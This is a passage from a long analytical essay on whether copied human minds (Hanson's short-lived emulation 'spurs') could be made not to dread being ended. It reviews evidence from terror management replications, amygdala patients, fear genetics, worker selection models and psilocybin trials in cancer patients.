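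In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 participants. Some participants wrote about their own death, and then everyone rated two essayists, one favourable to the United States and one critical of it. In the original experiment, people who had thought about death preferred the favourable essayist more strongly. To test whether expert help made replication more likely, the replicators randomly assigned about half the laboratories to work from the published description and gave the others a procedure developed with advice from experts on the theory behind the experiment. Neither group found the effect.

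The journal version of Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) kept 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants after exclusions. The estimated effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.17. At least one of the original authors had said he would not run the study in the months around the 2016 presidential election, when American patriotism may have been an unusual thing to measure.

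Pyszczynski later co-wrote a commentary arguing that the effect appeared when the analysis followed the replicators' preregistered plan more closely. The psychologist Inzlicht answered in a 2025 post, *Psychologists Have Been Wrong About Death For 40 Years*, that the plan allowed several analyses and only one gave a hint of an effect. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reanalyzes the data under many different assumptions, and most of the results counted against the effect. Other attempts to replicate it have also failed, including the experiments in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States.

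The many older studies may not be strong evidence. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed between 643 and 825 of them, using several methods to correct for journals' preference for positive results. Inzlicht describes its conclusions as mixed, with modest effects that vary greatly between studies. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) reanalysed the review's data. By one method, it estimated that a typical study had only a 25 percent chance of detecting its effect, though this is well above the 5 percent expected if there were no effect. Another method put the typical effect close to zero. Steven Heine, a co-author of the review, defended the theory in a reply that Inzlicht published a week after his own post.

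These failures matter less for spurs than they seem to, because the experimenters measured what people thought of essay writers, which is only indirectly related to whether people dread dying. A person could be terrified of death without becoming more patriotic.

Some of the theory's simpler claims have held up better. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) had 22 laboratories in 11 countries ask participants to write about either their own death or dental pain. The participants then made words from letters or completed fragments, such as one that could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who wrote about death produced more death-related words, especially when they did the task immediately, so thinking about death does keep the subject in mind for a while. The experiment did not measure whether participants were afraid.

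*Putting the Terror in Terror Management Theory*, a review in a psychology journal, reports that until recently few researchers had studied the theory's central claim, that awareness of death causes anxiety. In the experiments it describes, heightened awareness of death raised anxiety and lowered well-being, but only in some people. These experiments reminded participants of a death they expected at some unknown time, so they don't show how people feel when they know the hour of their death, as a spur would.

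When Randolph Ochsmann, a German psychologist, failed to reproduce the early results of the theory's founders, they found that he had used far more dramatic reminders of death than they had. He succeeded once he switched to milder ones. They concluded that people cling to their culture when thoughts of death are at the edge of awareness, but take practical steps to avoid dying when they think about it directly. Pyszczynski had done this when he found the lump. A spur with an hour left would probably be thinking directly about its ending, so even the theory's supporters should expect it to look for a way out.

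### The woman without an amygdala

If a copied mind dreads its ending, operators might consider deleting the part of the brain responsible. The obvious candidate is the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain that neuroscientists have long connected with fear. A rare genetic disorder called Urbach-Wiethe disease destroyed both amygdalae in a woman known as S.M. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, tried to frighten her with live snakes and spiders, a haunted house and horror films. She said that she hated snakes, but in a pet shop she held one and was fascinated by it. She also reported very little fear on questionnaires that covered fears ranging from public speaking to death.

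S.M.'s answers give some support to the idea that deleting the amygdala would also remove dread of death. But the questionnaire was about death in general, and she was not facing a scheduled death when she filled it in.

In 2013, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues reported in *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage* that S.M. could panic after all. They asked her and a pair of identical twins with the same damage to inhale air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which is safe for a single breath but produces a strong feeling of suffocation. All three patients had panic attacks, compared with three of twelve healthy volunteers.

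People can therefore feel fear without an amygdala. It seems to matter most for dangers that a person sees or hears, while carbon dioxide acts inside the body and can apparently cause panic through other parts of the brain. The high rate of panic among the patients suggests that a healthy amygdala might help restrain it, though three people are too few to establish that. An operator who deleted the amygdala to make spurs calm could make some kinds of panic more likely.

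The experiment's implications for dread of death are less clear, because dread can arise without a visible threat or a change in the blood. Encouragingly for operators, healthy volunteers tended to become physically aroused as they waited to inhale the gas, but the patients did not. If a spur's dread resembles this anticipation, deleting the amygdala might reduce it, leaving the spur able to panic only if something went wrong inside its simulated body.

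S.M. and the twins also lost their amygdalae to a disease that damages the tissue gradually, so their brains may have had years to adjust. An emulation whose amygdalae were deleted would lose them all at once, as an adult, while its other circuits were still set up to work with them.

S.M.'s life shows how dangerous such a change can be. A man once held a knife to her throat in a park at night, and she walked through the same park the next day. She has been the victim of several crimes, which the researchers attributed partly to her difficulty in recognizing danger. A spur that does an hour of bookkeeping would not face a knife attack, but its mind could be stolen. Hanson expects most emulations to fear such theft, which could lead to slavery, torture or exposed secrets. A fearless spur might know about this danger and still trust a stranger who asked for its access codes.

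### Changing a program that nobody understands

Hanson's comparison with porting explains why he expects editing to be difficult. A programmer who has moved a program to a new machine without understanding it can still delete a block of code or double a number and see whether the program still runs. But she can't remove one unwanted behaviour, because she doesn't know which lines produce it, and other behaviours may use the same lines.

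Fears may be especially hard to edit out of brains because of how brains evolved. Hanson wrote in 1994 that biology mostly left the brain's old, complex systems alone and added new functions by wrapping new modules around them. If so, dread of death would be a recent ability to foresee one's own ending, connected to alarm systems much older than humans. Deleting the alarm would also affect every other fear, as it did for S.M. Deleting the foresight would damage the planning that makes the emulation worth employing, and a spur that could no longer understand its ending could not be said to accept it.

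Hanson's limit on editing is less strict than it sounds. *The Age of Em* describes a labour market with a thousand useful tweaks available, which could be combined into 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. Most combinations would presumably be useless or harmful, but Hanson gives no reason to rule out one that weakens dread of death while leaving the worker competent.

Shulman considered software changes that would mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expected most of them to leave emulations "cognitively impaired or mentally ill", but thought a few might raise productivity. As in his training scheme, experimenters would keep the successes and delete the failures, and some of the successful changes might work in unrelated emulations. His warning therefore also describes a way to do the research, which again depends on experimenters being free to delete emulations.

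This is circular if the aim is to create copies that accept deletion. The experimenters would have to create and delete thousands of minds that still have the ordinary human attitude to death, many of them also damaged, before finding the right tweak. Shulman also worried that competition could force emulations to adopt changes that increase output at the risk of insanity or altered values. Owners who could save money by removing a worker's objections would have a reason to accept some damage to the worker's mind.

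### Altering and rerunning

In the opening of *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, the writer argues that software would be much easier to change than Hanson assumes. Engineers could make any neuron in an emulation fire at will. They could also set how much of each chemical messenger a cell released and how many receptors it had, including in combinations that never occur in a living brain. The writer expects this to let them rewire what causes pleasure and pain. They could also run billions of experiments cheaply, and would quickly learn how the brain's structure produces its functions.

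Hanson noted in 1994 that experimenters could combine crude modifications of emulations with reruns from identical starting points. Two groups of people always differ in many ways, which is one reason psychologists needed thousands of participants to look for the small effects of death reminders. With emulations, an experimenter could start two copies from the same saved state, make one change to one of them, and attribute any lasting difference beyond random noise to that change. The experimenter could use the same method to find out whether writing about death frightens a particular mind more than writing about dental pain does.

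The number of trials would also matter less than it does today. Suppose engineers tried a million edits and watched each edited copy for three subjective hours. One emulation running at human speed would need about 340 years. A thousand emulations running at the thousandfold speed Hanson considers typical would need three hours. Blind search therefore looks practical for a mature emulation economy, though impossible for the makers of the first slow, expensive emulation.

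The engineers would still need to know which edited copies to keep. Suppose they score each copy by whether it works well and stops on time without complaint. The highest-scoring copy might be free of dread, but it might also be terrified and unable to show it, or too dull to think about the future. A larger search would not help, because it would also find more copies that score well without being calm. To select for acceptance, the engineers would need a reliable way to recognize it, or enough understanding of the brain to know what an edit had changed.

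Such understanding might make emulated workers unnecessary. The forum writer argues that employers who could alter emulations so thoroughly would prefer purpose-built systems, loosely based on the brain, that have no personhood and to which they owe nothing. Hanson agrees that the era of emulations would end once people understood the brain well enough to modify it substantially. So engineers might learn to remove the dread of death only when employers had little further use for copied people. Until then, operators would have to rely on crude tweaks or on copying people who are naturally less fearful.

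### What today's brain models suggest

Brain research in 2025 and 2026 gives only a rough idea of how long that period might last. Researchers can already alter the Berkeley group's fruit fly model and run it again, but they needed living flies to find out which of its predictions were right. They could check an edit that calmed a human emulation against a living person only if they could make the same change with a drug or find a patient with the same damage.

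Most current brain models still leave out the modulating chemicals that engineers might adjust to reduce fear. A human amygdala has roughly a thousand times the volume of the largest mapped sample of human brain, and the circuits that produced panic in patient S.M. probably extend well beyond the amygdala.

These gaps support Hanson's assumption that people will not soon be able to redesign a human mind, but they also cast doubt on his expectation that a working emulation could come first. He recognized that a sane emulation would need an accurate model of emotional regulation. If its makers could build that model by measuring each small part of the brain, they might still know nothing about why the person was afraid. If the measurements fell short, as they do for the fly, the makers would have to adjust the emotional systems until the emulation behaved like the person, and they would learn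 in the process which settings made it more or less afraid.

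## Choosing people who would mind least

If operators can't remove the dread of death from an emulation, they can instead copy people who have little of it. Hanson relies mainly on this approach. It can work only if people differ widely in how they feel about dying, and if some of the least fearful are also good at their jobs.

### How widely people differ

Psychologists measure fear of death with questionnaires, and scores vary widely. *The Relationship of Fear of Death Between Neuroticism and Anxiety* describes a survey of about 300 adults during the Covid-19 pandemic. The average score was 5.43, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.52. Women scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than men on average. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would still fear death more than a randomly chosen woman about a third of the time, so operators could infer little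 about a candidate's fear of death from their sex.

Personality is also a weak guide. In the Covid survey, neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry and distress easily, had a correlation of 0.21 with fear of death. If operators kept only the least neurotic one percent of candidates, the group would average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean in neuroticism but only about 0.6 below it in fear of death (0.21 times 2.7). Many of them would still fear death as much as the average person. General anxiety had a correlation of 0.41 with fear of death, so keeping the least anxious one percent instead would lower the average fear of death by about 1.1 standard deviations.

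These links may be stronger in people who have a reason to think about dying. *A meta-analysis of death anxiety in people living with or beyond cancer* combined 14 studies and found a correlation of 0.59 between death anxiety and general anxiety, though the results varied greatly between studies and the link was weaker in older patients. A spur with an hour left is more like a patient with a bad prognosis than like someone filling in a survey, so a candidate's everyday anxiety might predict the spur's reaction better than the Covid survey suggests. However, the gap between the two correlations could also come from different questionnaires.

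A total score may also measure the wrong fears. According to *The Effect of Death Anxiety on Work Passion*, death anxiety includes fear of one's own death, other people's deaths, the process of dying, dead bodies, what happens to one's body and what might come after death. Someone who dreads a slow, painful decline could score high and still make a calm spur, because a spur would not go through one. Operators would learn more by asking candidates how they would feel about stopping while a near-duplicate carried on.

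Age has mixed effects. Hanson expects most working emulations to have lived at least 50 subjective years, and expects people to become less neurotic and more composed as they age. In the Covid survey, older people were less neurotic but feared death slightly more. The virus was most dangerous to the old, so older people may not fear death more in ordinary times. Still, a candidate could become calmer in general without fearing death less.

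Hanson also expects successful emulations to be religious, because he thinks religious people are more productive. Belief in an afterlife might calm a spur, but the spur would still expect to die, so its attitude would be closer to the soldier's acceptance than to the forgetting view. A religious spur would also have to decide whether it has a soul of its own. Hanson notes that traditional religions would need to clarify their doctrines on the death and sins of copies. If priests taught that all copies of a person share one soul, the forgetting view would be easier to believe, but if they taught that copies have no souls, a spur could not expect an afterlife.

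### Genes, experience and copying

Researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. *A developmental-genetic analysis of common fears from early adolescence to early adulthood* (1983) reports a 51-question survey of fears given to more than 2,600 people, including more than 400 pairs of twins. Researchers grouped the answers into several types of fear, including fear of one's own death, and found that genes influenced every type, but to different degrees. Among 354 pairs aged 14 to 34, the influence of genes on the fear of one's own death changed with age.

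A child who is prone to fear death may just be prone to anxiety. *The genetic and environmental structure of fear and anxiety in juvenile twins* (2019) measured five fears, including fear of death, and four kinds of anxiety in 373 pairs of twins aged 9 to 14. The best-fitting model had one genetic factor that affected all nine, plus genetic influences specific to each. If this also holds for adults, people who inherit a low fear of death will tend to inherit a low fear of other things. That may be pleasant for them, but too little fear can be dangerous, as it was for S.M., the woman without an amygdala.

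Estimates for related conditions give a rough idea of how strong the genetic influence could be. *Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance* puts the heritability of several anxiety disorders between about 30 and 60 percent, meaning that genes account for that share of the differences between people. The figures are lower for learning to fear a particular signal. In *Evidence for distinct genetic and environmental influences on fear acquisition and extinction*, 1,937 twins used a smartphone app that repeatedly played a loud noise after one of two shapes, and later showed the shapes without the noise. Genes accounted for 15 percent of the differences in how people learned to expect the noise, 30 percent in how that expectation consolidated, and 15 percent in how it faded. Dread of death could follow a different pattern from the cue-driven fear measured in this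 experiment.

Heritability matters less to operators than to a breeder, because a scan copies learned traits as well as inherited ones. If a woman lost her fear of death while nursing her dying father, her emulation would lack that fear too, just as it would if the cause were genetic. Genes would matter mainly for finding candidates, since the relatives of a fearless person would be worth interviewing.

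### A woman who feels almost no fear

Surveys of a few hundred people will usually miss the rarest cases. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, was in her sixties when doctors noticed that she needed almost no painkillers after an operation on her hand. In 2019 a team led by geneticists at University College London reported that she lacked a small piece of DNA in a region they named FAAH-OUT and had a common variant of the neighbouring gene, FAAH. The enzyme made from FAAH breaks down anandamide, which acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis, and Cameron has unusually high levels of anandamide in her blood. She feels almost no pain, scored zero on a standard anxiety questionnaire, and says she did not panic even in a car accident.

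Cameron often burned or cut herself without noticing, and she is forgetful, sometimes losing a word in the middle of a sentence. Spurs in a virtual office would not face such injuries, so insensitivity to pain would do them little harm, but forgetting words might make them worse at their work. Even so, Cameron has worked and raised a family, which suggests that a person can have very little fear and still be competent.

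However, Cameron is only one person, and nobody has asked an emulation of her to stop. We can't tell from her calm whether she would regard a copy's ending as forgetting or as death. Her copy might calmly conclude that it was about to die and refuse to be ended.

A scan could also easily miss Jo Cameron's calm. If her emulation copied her wiring perfectly but had an average level of anandamide, it might have ordinary fears.

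### Hanson's selection argument

Hanson expects competition to select unusual people without anyone planning it. His 1994 essay begins the argument with the speed of copying. A new copy is an adult who can work immediately, so the number of emulations can grow as fast as someone will pay for the hardware.

As the number of workers grows, wages fall. Emulations who think a poor life is not worth living stop making copies, while the others continue. Because copying preserves values and lenders seek out suitable people, most emulations soon have the values "of the few initial uploads with the most extreme values". After that, values change only as fast as people drift with age or adapt to harsh circumstances.

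Attitudes to death are subject to the same pressure. An original who is happy to make short-lived copies can underbid one who refuses. Writing about Hanson's *The Age of Em* in *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) says it is almost irrelevant whether deletion is death, because some emulations will believe it isn't, and they will be the ones who volunteer. He finds this more worrying than Hanson does, and points out that such an economy could ignore the moral horror of 99 percent of people by copying the one percent who don't object.

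Hanson's argument requires two attitudes that may not go together. His winners value life even when it is hard or short, so they make copies at wages others would refuse. But someone who would rather live in poverty than not live at all might also be especially reluctant to stop living. The forgetting view can reconcile these attitudes, since a person might prize the life of the whole family of copies and care little about losing any one afternoon of it. Hanson therefore needs people who have both a strong attachment to life and an unusual idea of what it includes, and they may be rarer than people with only one of these traits.

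A copy might also agree to such an arrangement for reasons other than calm. Alexander describes a retirement scheme in which thousands of copies pool their savings and all but one, chosen at random, disappear. A copy might join because it hopes to be the survivor. Competition would reward this willingness to gamble, but the willingness would not help a spur, which has no chance of winning.

### Why selection may miss the last minutes

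In Hanson's scheme, an attitude spreads when those who hold it make copies that go on to make more copies. Spurs don't do this, so whatever a spur comes to feel in its last hour disappears with it, and the next spur starts from a template that never felt it. Competition can affect spurs only through their originals, who must be willing to make spurs and earn enough from the spurs' work to afford more.

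Worker ants seldom reproduce, so natural selection shapes their behaviour through its effect on the colony's reproduction. If ants can suffer, selection would act on their suffering only where it affected the colony. Similarly, competition among emulations would not select against fear that did the original no harm.

The output lost to dread depends on when the dread starts. If a spur has an hour to work and spends half of it too afraid to do anything, its original loses half the output and soon loses customers to calmer workers. If dread spoils only the last three minutes, the loss is 5 percent, which could still matter when wages are near subsistence. If the spur panics only after handing in its work, the original loses nothing. Over time, competition should therefore reduce fear that interrupts work much more than fear that follows it.

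The fear might still matter if others found out about it. Hanson expects emulations to record their lives, and to watch older copies of themselves to see what their own futures will be like. An original who watched her spur's terrified last minute might never make another, but she doesn't have to watch. Originals who chose not to watch would make more spurs, earn more and copy themselves more often than those who watched. Competition might then favour people who avoid watching, and they would sincerely report that their spurs were fine.

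Even effective selection can only choose among the attitudes that scanned people and their copies already have. Hanson expects the million copies of a popular worker to try to be different from one another, as identical twins who live together do, so a family's attitudes to death could diverge. This would give competition more variety to act on, but an original might also lose the calm for which operators chose her.

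### Who would volunteer first

The earliest emulations might come from people who are unusually afraid of death. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many early emulations "might well be" cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains. Cryonics patients are people who paid to have their bodies or brains preserved at very low temperatures after death, in the hope of being revived. Most of them presumably did so because they badly wanted to go on living.

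A person who hopes to return as software might still be a good candidate, because she probably accepts that a copy can continue her life, and the forgetting view depends on that idea. But her spur would remember arranging to live for centuries and would find that it had an hour. It could take comfort in the thought that the original would live for centuries. Whether it did would depend on whether she had wanted her life to continue or had wanted to avoid experiencing her own end, and she may never have needed to distinguish the two.

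Operators could not interview frozen patients before scanning them. Hanson advised such patients to consider giving explicit permission to become uploads, but agreeing to be revived does not mean agreeing to have copies made that end within hours. Operators would first have to wake the patient as an emulation and ask about such copies.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers and the scans to destroy their brains. A healthy professional who agreed to this would be giving up her body, so she would need great confidence that the emulation would be her. That confidence would make her a better candidate than someone who agreed because she was dying and had no alternative. But she might also have agreed for money, fame or a very long life, and a spur would get none of these.

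The character of the first volunteers matters because they could be hard to displace. Hanson thought that if scanning were expensive compared with copying, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. If one person in 100 has the attitude that spurs need, and the makers scanned 40 people without regard to it, the chance that none of them had it would be about two-thirds. If they scanned 1,000, they would almost certainly find someone, unless the volunteers were unusually fearful. If only one volunteer in 1,000 had the attitude, the chance of finding nobody suitable among 1,000 would still be more than a third.

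Shulman recommends shaping the character of early emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation". He wants to preserve humane values in general, but the same methods could help find people who would accept being ended. Those choosing would need influence over the first scans, before the earliest workers had gained years of experience.

### What choosing for calm would cost

Choosing people for their attitude to death means passing over better workers. As a simple model, suppose that one candidate in 100 has the required attitude, the attitude is unrelated to productivity, and productivity follows a bell curve. In a pool of 1,000 people, about ten qualify, and the best of them will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of all 1,000. In a pool of 100 million, a million people qualify, and the best of them averages about 4.9, compared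 with 5.7 for the best of everyone. The loss shrinks from 1.7 standard deviations to about 0.8 because the best score in a large group rises only slowly as the group grows.

How much money an operator loses by choosing the calm worker depends on how much workers differ in output. If one standard deviation is worth 20 percent of an average worker's output, the best of the 1,000 produces 1.65 times the average and the best of the ten who qualify produces 1.31 times. The calm worker produces 21 percent less than the best of the 1,000. Because spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, an operator would still do better with spurs of the calm worker than with the best worker living through whole days.

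The operator could instead make spurs of the best worker and put up with their fear. The calm worker is the better choice only if fear would reduce the output of the best worker's spurs by more than 21 percent, or 8 percent in the pool of 100 million. Dread that begins only after a spur has handed in its work doesn't reduce its output. In that case, a profit-seeking operator would choose the frightened worker unless the law forbade it or customers or the worker herself objected.

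These figures change if calm people tend to be better or worse workers. The one percent with the required attitude average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on it. If the attitude has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, they are also about 0.5 standard deviations more productive than average, and the best of ten such people rises from 1.5 to 2.0 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of −0.2, the best of ten falls to 1.0. The table shows the output an operator gives up by choosing the best candidate who has the attitude instead of the best worker in the pool.

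| Correlation between the attitude and productivity | Output lost, 1,000 candidates | Output lost, 100 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 27% | 14% |
| 0 | 21% | 8% |
| +0.2 | 15% | 4% |

There is some evidence that productive people tend to fear death less. Hanson lists low neuroticism and conscientiousness among their traits, and less neurotic people fear death a little less. *Big Five Personality Model-based study of death coping self-efficacy in clinical nurses* found that more conscientious nurses were more confident that they could cope with death (a correlation of 0.36). But that score includes caring for dying patients and handling grief, which a conscientious nurse might do well while dreading her own death. The correlation was 0.20 for the part of the questionnaire on preparing for death. The Covid survey measured fear of death more directly and found almost no relationship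 with conscientiousness (0.04).

The correlation could also be negative. Some people may work hard because they know their time is short or want to leave something behind, and the calmest candidates might lack that motive. I don't expect either effect to be large, since fear of death is only weakly related to the personality traits in these surveys, but none of the surveys measured job performance.

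An economy would also need more than one kind of worker. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, each consisting of all the copies of one person. In a pool of 100 million, the top 1,000 people with the right attitude would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.5 for the top 1,000 overall. That difference would reduce output by about 12 percent. In a pool of 1,000, ten people would have to supply the spurs for every occupation, and some would be below average at everything.

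The weakest assumption is that one person in 100 would qualify. This is a guess, and the full criteria for feeling an ending as forgetting are demanding. If one person in ten held the belief and one in ten of those felt calm about it, only one in 100 would meet those two conditions, and they would still have to stay calm and stop willingly as a spur. If only one person in 10,000 met every condition, a pool of 100 million would still contain 10,000 suitable people, and the best of them would produce about 17 percent less than the best worker overall. A pool of 1,000 would have a 90 percent chance of containing nobody suitable, in which case its operators would have to change the minds they had.

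## Drugs that lower the fear of death

Operators with a good emulated worker who dreads being ended would naturally think of drugs, since doctors often use drugs whose effects they only partly understand to change how people feel. Trials of psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms, suggest that one dose can make some cancer patients less afraid of dying for months. Sedatives work much faster, but there is little evidence that they change how people feel about death.

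### What a drug would be for an emulation

Many psychiatric drugs act on receptors, the proteins through which brain cells detect chemical messengers. The body turns psilocybin into psilocin, which activates the serotonin 2A receptor. Engineers could reproduce this effect in an emulation by changing the numbers that describe its 2A receptors, so that the modelled cells behave as if psilocin were attached. They could later change the numbers back. They would not need to know why psilocin affects anyone's attitude to death.

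Most tweaks would impair an emulation, but a simulated drug would be a tweak that imitates a change many human brains have already gone through. Ross, Bossis and colleagues (2016) write in *Rapid and sustained symptom reduction following psilocybin treatment for anxiety and depression* that researchers have given people about 2,000 doses of psilocybin in controlled settings since the early 1990s without a serious medical or psychiatric reaction.

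Simulating a drug requires a model of its receptors, their locations and their effects on each cell, which most current brain models leave out. Operators could instead give the drug to the living person before scanning her, but the scan would then have to capture whatever the drug had changed. Griffiths, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety*, note that scientists have not yet established how the lasting effects alter the brain's networks.

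If the model included the chemistry, the simulated drug would be easier to control than the real one. Engineers could switch it off at once if a session went badly. They could also prevent the vomiting and raised blood pressure that some patients experience.

### Treating the template or the spur

Operators could treat the template once, so that every copy starts out changed, or treat each spur near its end. Psilocybin is better suited to the template because its effects last for hours. In the trial run by Griffiths and colleagues, the effects of a high dose usually peaked between 90 minutes and three hours after the patient swallowed it, and faded over the next three hours. A spur with three hours to live would be unable to work for most of that time. Patients also spent around 15 hours talking with staff before and after their sessions.

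These costs are small for a template. If its attitudes need five weeks to settle, which is when the researchers first measured the lasting effects, that takes 840 hours of subjective time, or about 50 minutes of real time at the thousandfold speed Hanson considers typical. If the template then produces a million spurs that each work for an hour, those five weeks add less than 0.1% to the cost of computing, and the template could work during most of them anyway.

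With copying, the duration of the drug's effect would also matter less. A patient needs relief for the rest of her life, but every spur starts from the same saved state, so the effect only has to last until the spur finishes its task. Operators could save the template on its calmest day, much as Shulman would save a worker at its most productive.

However, a template learns to be calm while it expects to keep living, and its spur has to stay calm when it will be ended in a few hours. The cancer patients were similar to the template in that none of them knew when they would die, and about a third had cancer that had not returned or spread.

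A sedative's effect is temporary, so operators would have to give it to each spur, either from the start or shortly before the end.

### The cancer trials

At Johns Hopkins University, Griffiths and colleagues recruited people with potentially life-threatening cancer and a diagnosis of anxiety or depression. Fifty-one completed at least one of two sessions, which were held about five weeks apart in random order. In one session, patients took a high dose of psilocybin, which for nearly all of them was 22 milligrams per 70 kilograms of body weight. In the other, they took a very low dose, intended as a placebo. Patients lay on a couch with an eye mask and headphones, while two staff members encouraged them to "trust, let go and be open".

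Five weeks after the first session, patients filled in a death acceptance questionnaire, which measures the absence of anxiety about death. The average score had risen from 29.1 to 36.2 in the group that started with the high dose, and from 28.1 to 29.1 in the group that started with the low dose. The researchers put the difference at 0.97 standard deviations. If nearly everyone answered, the published averages and standard errors imply a smaller effect, between 0.7 and 0.8. Even with the smaller effect, the typical patient who had taken the high dose would accept death more readily than about three-quarters of the other group.

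Operators could expect a similar gain from keeping only the least anxious one percent of candidates, if the Covid survey is a good guide. Doing both might yield less than the sum of the two gains, because the patients began the trial in distress and a template chosen for its calm would have less room to improve.

Ross and colleagues at New York University gave 29 cancer patients either psilocybin or niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush, and swapped the treatments after seven weeks. All the patients also had psychotherapy. General anxiety fell sharply within a day of taking psilocybin. Seven weeks later, it had at least halved in 58 percent of those who had taken psilocybin first, compared with 14 percent of those who had taken niacin first. But scores on a questionnaire about death anxiety did not fall significantly.

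Both teams also used the Death Transcendence Scale, which measures positive attitudes to death, and the two trials gave nearly opposite results.

| Trial | What the questionnaire measured | Weeks after the first session | About six months after the second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and colleagues | Absence of anxiety about death | Better after the high dose (0.97) | Better than at the start (0.84) |
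| Griffiths and colleagues | Positive attitudes to death | No difference between doses | Better than at the start (0.58) |
| Ross and colleagues | Anxiety about death | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Ross and colleagues | Positive attitudes to death | No significant difference | Better than the niacin group had been at two weeks |

The results may differ because the trials were small. With about 14 patients in each group, the New York trial had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, so it does not refute the Johns Hopkins result. But the Johns Hopkins result comes from one questionnaire in one trial of 51 people.

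### Later follow-ups and newer trials

Cohorst and Kajonius (2026), in *Confronting mortality*, review the later evidence. Fifteen of the New York patients answered questionnaires again, on average 3.2 and 4.5 years after treatment. At 4.5 years, their death anxiety was 2.7 standard deviations below where it had started. The original trial found no significant fall on the same questionnaire, but it compared patients who had taken psilocybin with patients who had not. By the follow-up everyone had taken it, so the researchers could only compare patients with their earlier selves. Patients who were alive and well enough to answer after four years also had less reason to be afraid than when they enrolled.

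Their general distress also stayed low. *Psychedelic-Assisted Therapies for Psychosocial Symptoms in Cancer*, a 2025 review, reports that the average combined score for anxiety and depression fell from 16.5 before treatment to 4.4 at six to eight months, and was 7.3 at 4.5 years. *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry*, an August 2026 review, reports that between 71 and 80 percent of the participants, or about ten to twelve people, still had a clinically significant improvement at 4.5 years.

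Newer trials have tested cheaper ways to deliver the treatment. *The Emergence of Psilocybin in Psychiatry and Neuroscience* describes a trial in which 30 patients with cancer and major depression took 25 milligrams of psilocybin and had group therapy. Their depression fell greatly by the eighth week, but the trial had no placebo group. *Psychedelics for Cancer Pain and Associated Psychological Distress* covers a pilot study of 12 patients whose attitudes to death improved after group therapy with psilocybin and were still improved six months later.

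Some results were less encouraging. Eight Canadian patients who received psilocybin through a compassionate access scheme became less anxious and depressed, but their attitudes to death did not change, and one felt substantially worse afterwards. A trial of MDMA (ecstasy) found no significant fall in death anxiety among 17 people with life-threatening illnesses.

Cohorst and Kajonius combined eight studies of psychedelics and found an average improvement of 0.70 standard deviations in fear or acceptance of death. That figure compares people before and after taking a drug, without a control group, and the results varied greatly between studies. Most of the 3,050 participants came from surveys. The largest survey recruited 2,259 people who already said that an experience had changed their beliefs about death, so it cannot show how often psychedelics have that effect. There is much less controlled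 evidence in cancer patients. *Evaluating the effectiveness of psilocybin in alleviating distress among cancer patients*, a 2025 review, found only three randomized trials, with 92 patients in total.

### Hiding the drug from the patient

In most drug trials, neither patients nor staff know who has received the real drug, because people who expect to get better often report that they have. This is hard to arrange with psilocybin because a patient who sees visions for three hours can guess what she took, and nearly half of the Johns Hopkins patients had used hallucinogens before.

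Griffiths and colleagues tried to make the dose harder to guess by telling patients and staff that every session would involve psilocybin, that the dose could be anything from very low to high, and that people's sensitivity to it varied. At the end of each day, the staff marked their guess of the dose on a ten-centimetre line, placing high doses at 7.0 on average and low doses at 1.7. Some guesses were far off, but the staff could usually tell the doses apart. The clinicians who rated patients' anxiety and depression were not blind to the treatment either. Niacin probably hid the treatment less well in the New York trial, since flushed skin feels little like a psychedelic experience. Ross and colleagues list the limited blinding among their trial's weaknesses.

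Patients' general anxiety fell by about a third after the low dose, so expectation and attention clearly had some effect. But their acceptance of death hardly changed, so the care all patients received probably did not cause the high-dose group's gain in acceptance. That gain could still have come from patients realizing they had taken the high dose and expecting it to change them.

Spurs would inherit a template's calm whether it came from the drug or from the template's belief in the drug, so an operator might not care which it was. But if belief was enough, the operator could avoid the risks of changing the template's receptors. If patients had only said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear, a template might do the same, and its spurs would be no less frightened.

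### Why the fear falls

Patients might fear death less because they come to believe it is not the end. People who take psychedelics often describe contact with a greater reality or a higher consciousness, and someone who thinks her consciousness will return to it has less to fear. If the treatment works this way, it may comfort people with a false belief.

The philosopher Chris Letheby considers this objection in *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021) and argues that patients can benefit without believing in another world. On his account, psychedelics disrupt the brain's model of the self, which normally ties a person's thoughts and feelings to a single someone whose interests matter most. While the model is disrupted, patients find that experience can continue without the usual sense of being that someone. Afterwards they are less attached to the self, so threats to it trouble them less.

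The trials give Letheby some support. Fourteen of the 29 New York patients were atheists or agnostics, and religious or spiritual faith made no significant difference to how much patients' anxiety and depression improved. At Johns Hopkins, patients' spiritual well-being rose by about half, while their scores on a scale based on mainline Protestant belief rose only slightly. But with 29 patients, the New York trial could have detected only a very large difference between believers and non-believers. An atheist could also leave a session convinced that consciousness survives death without adopting the Protestant beliefs measured at Johns Hopkins.

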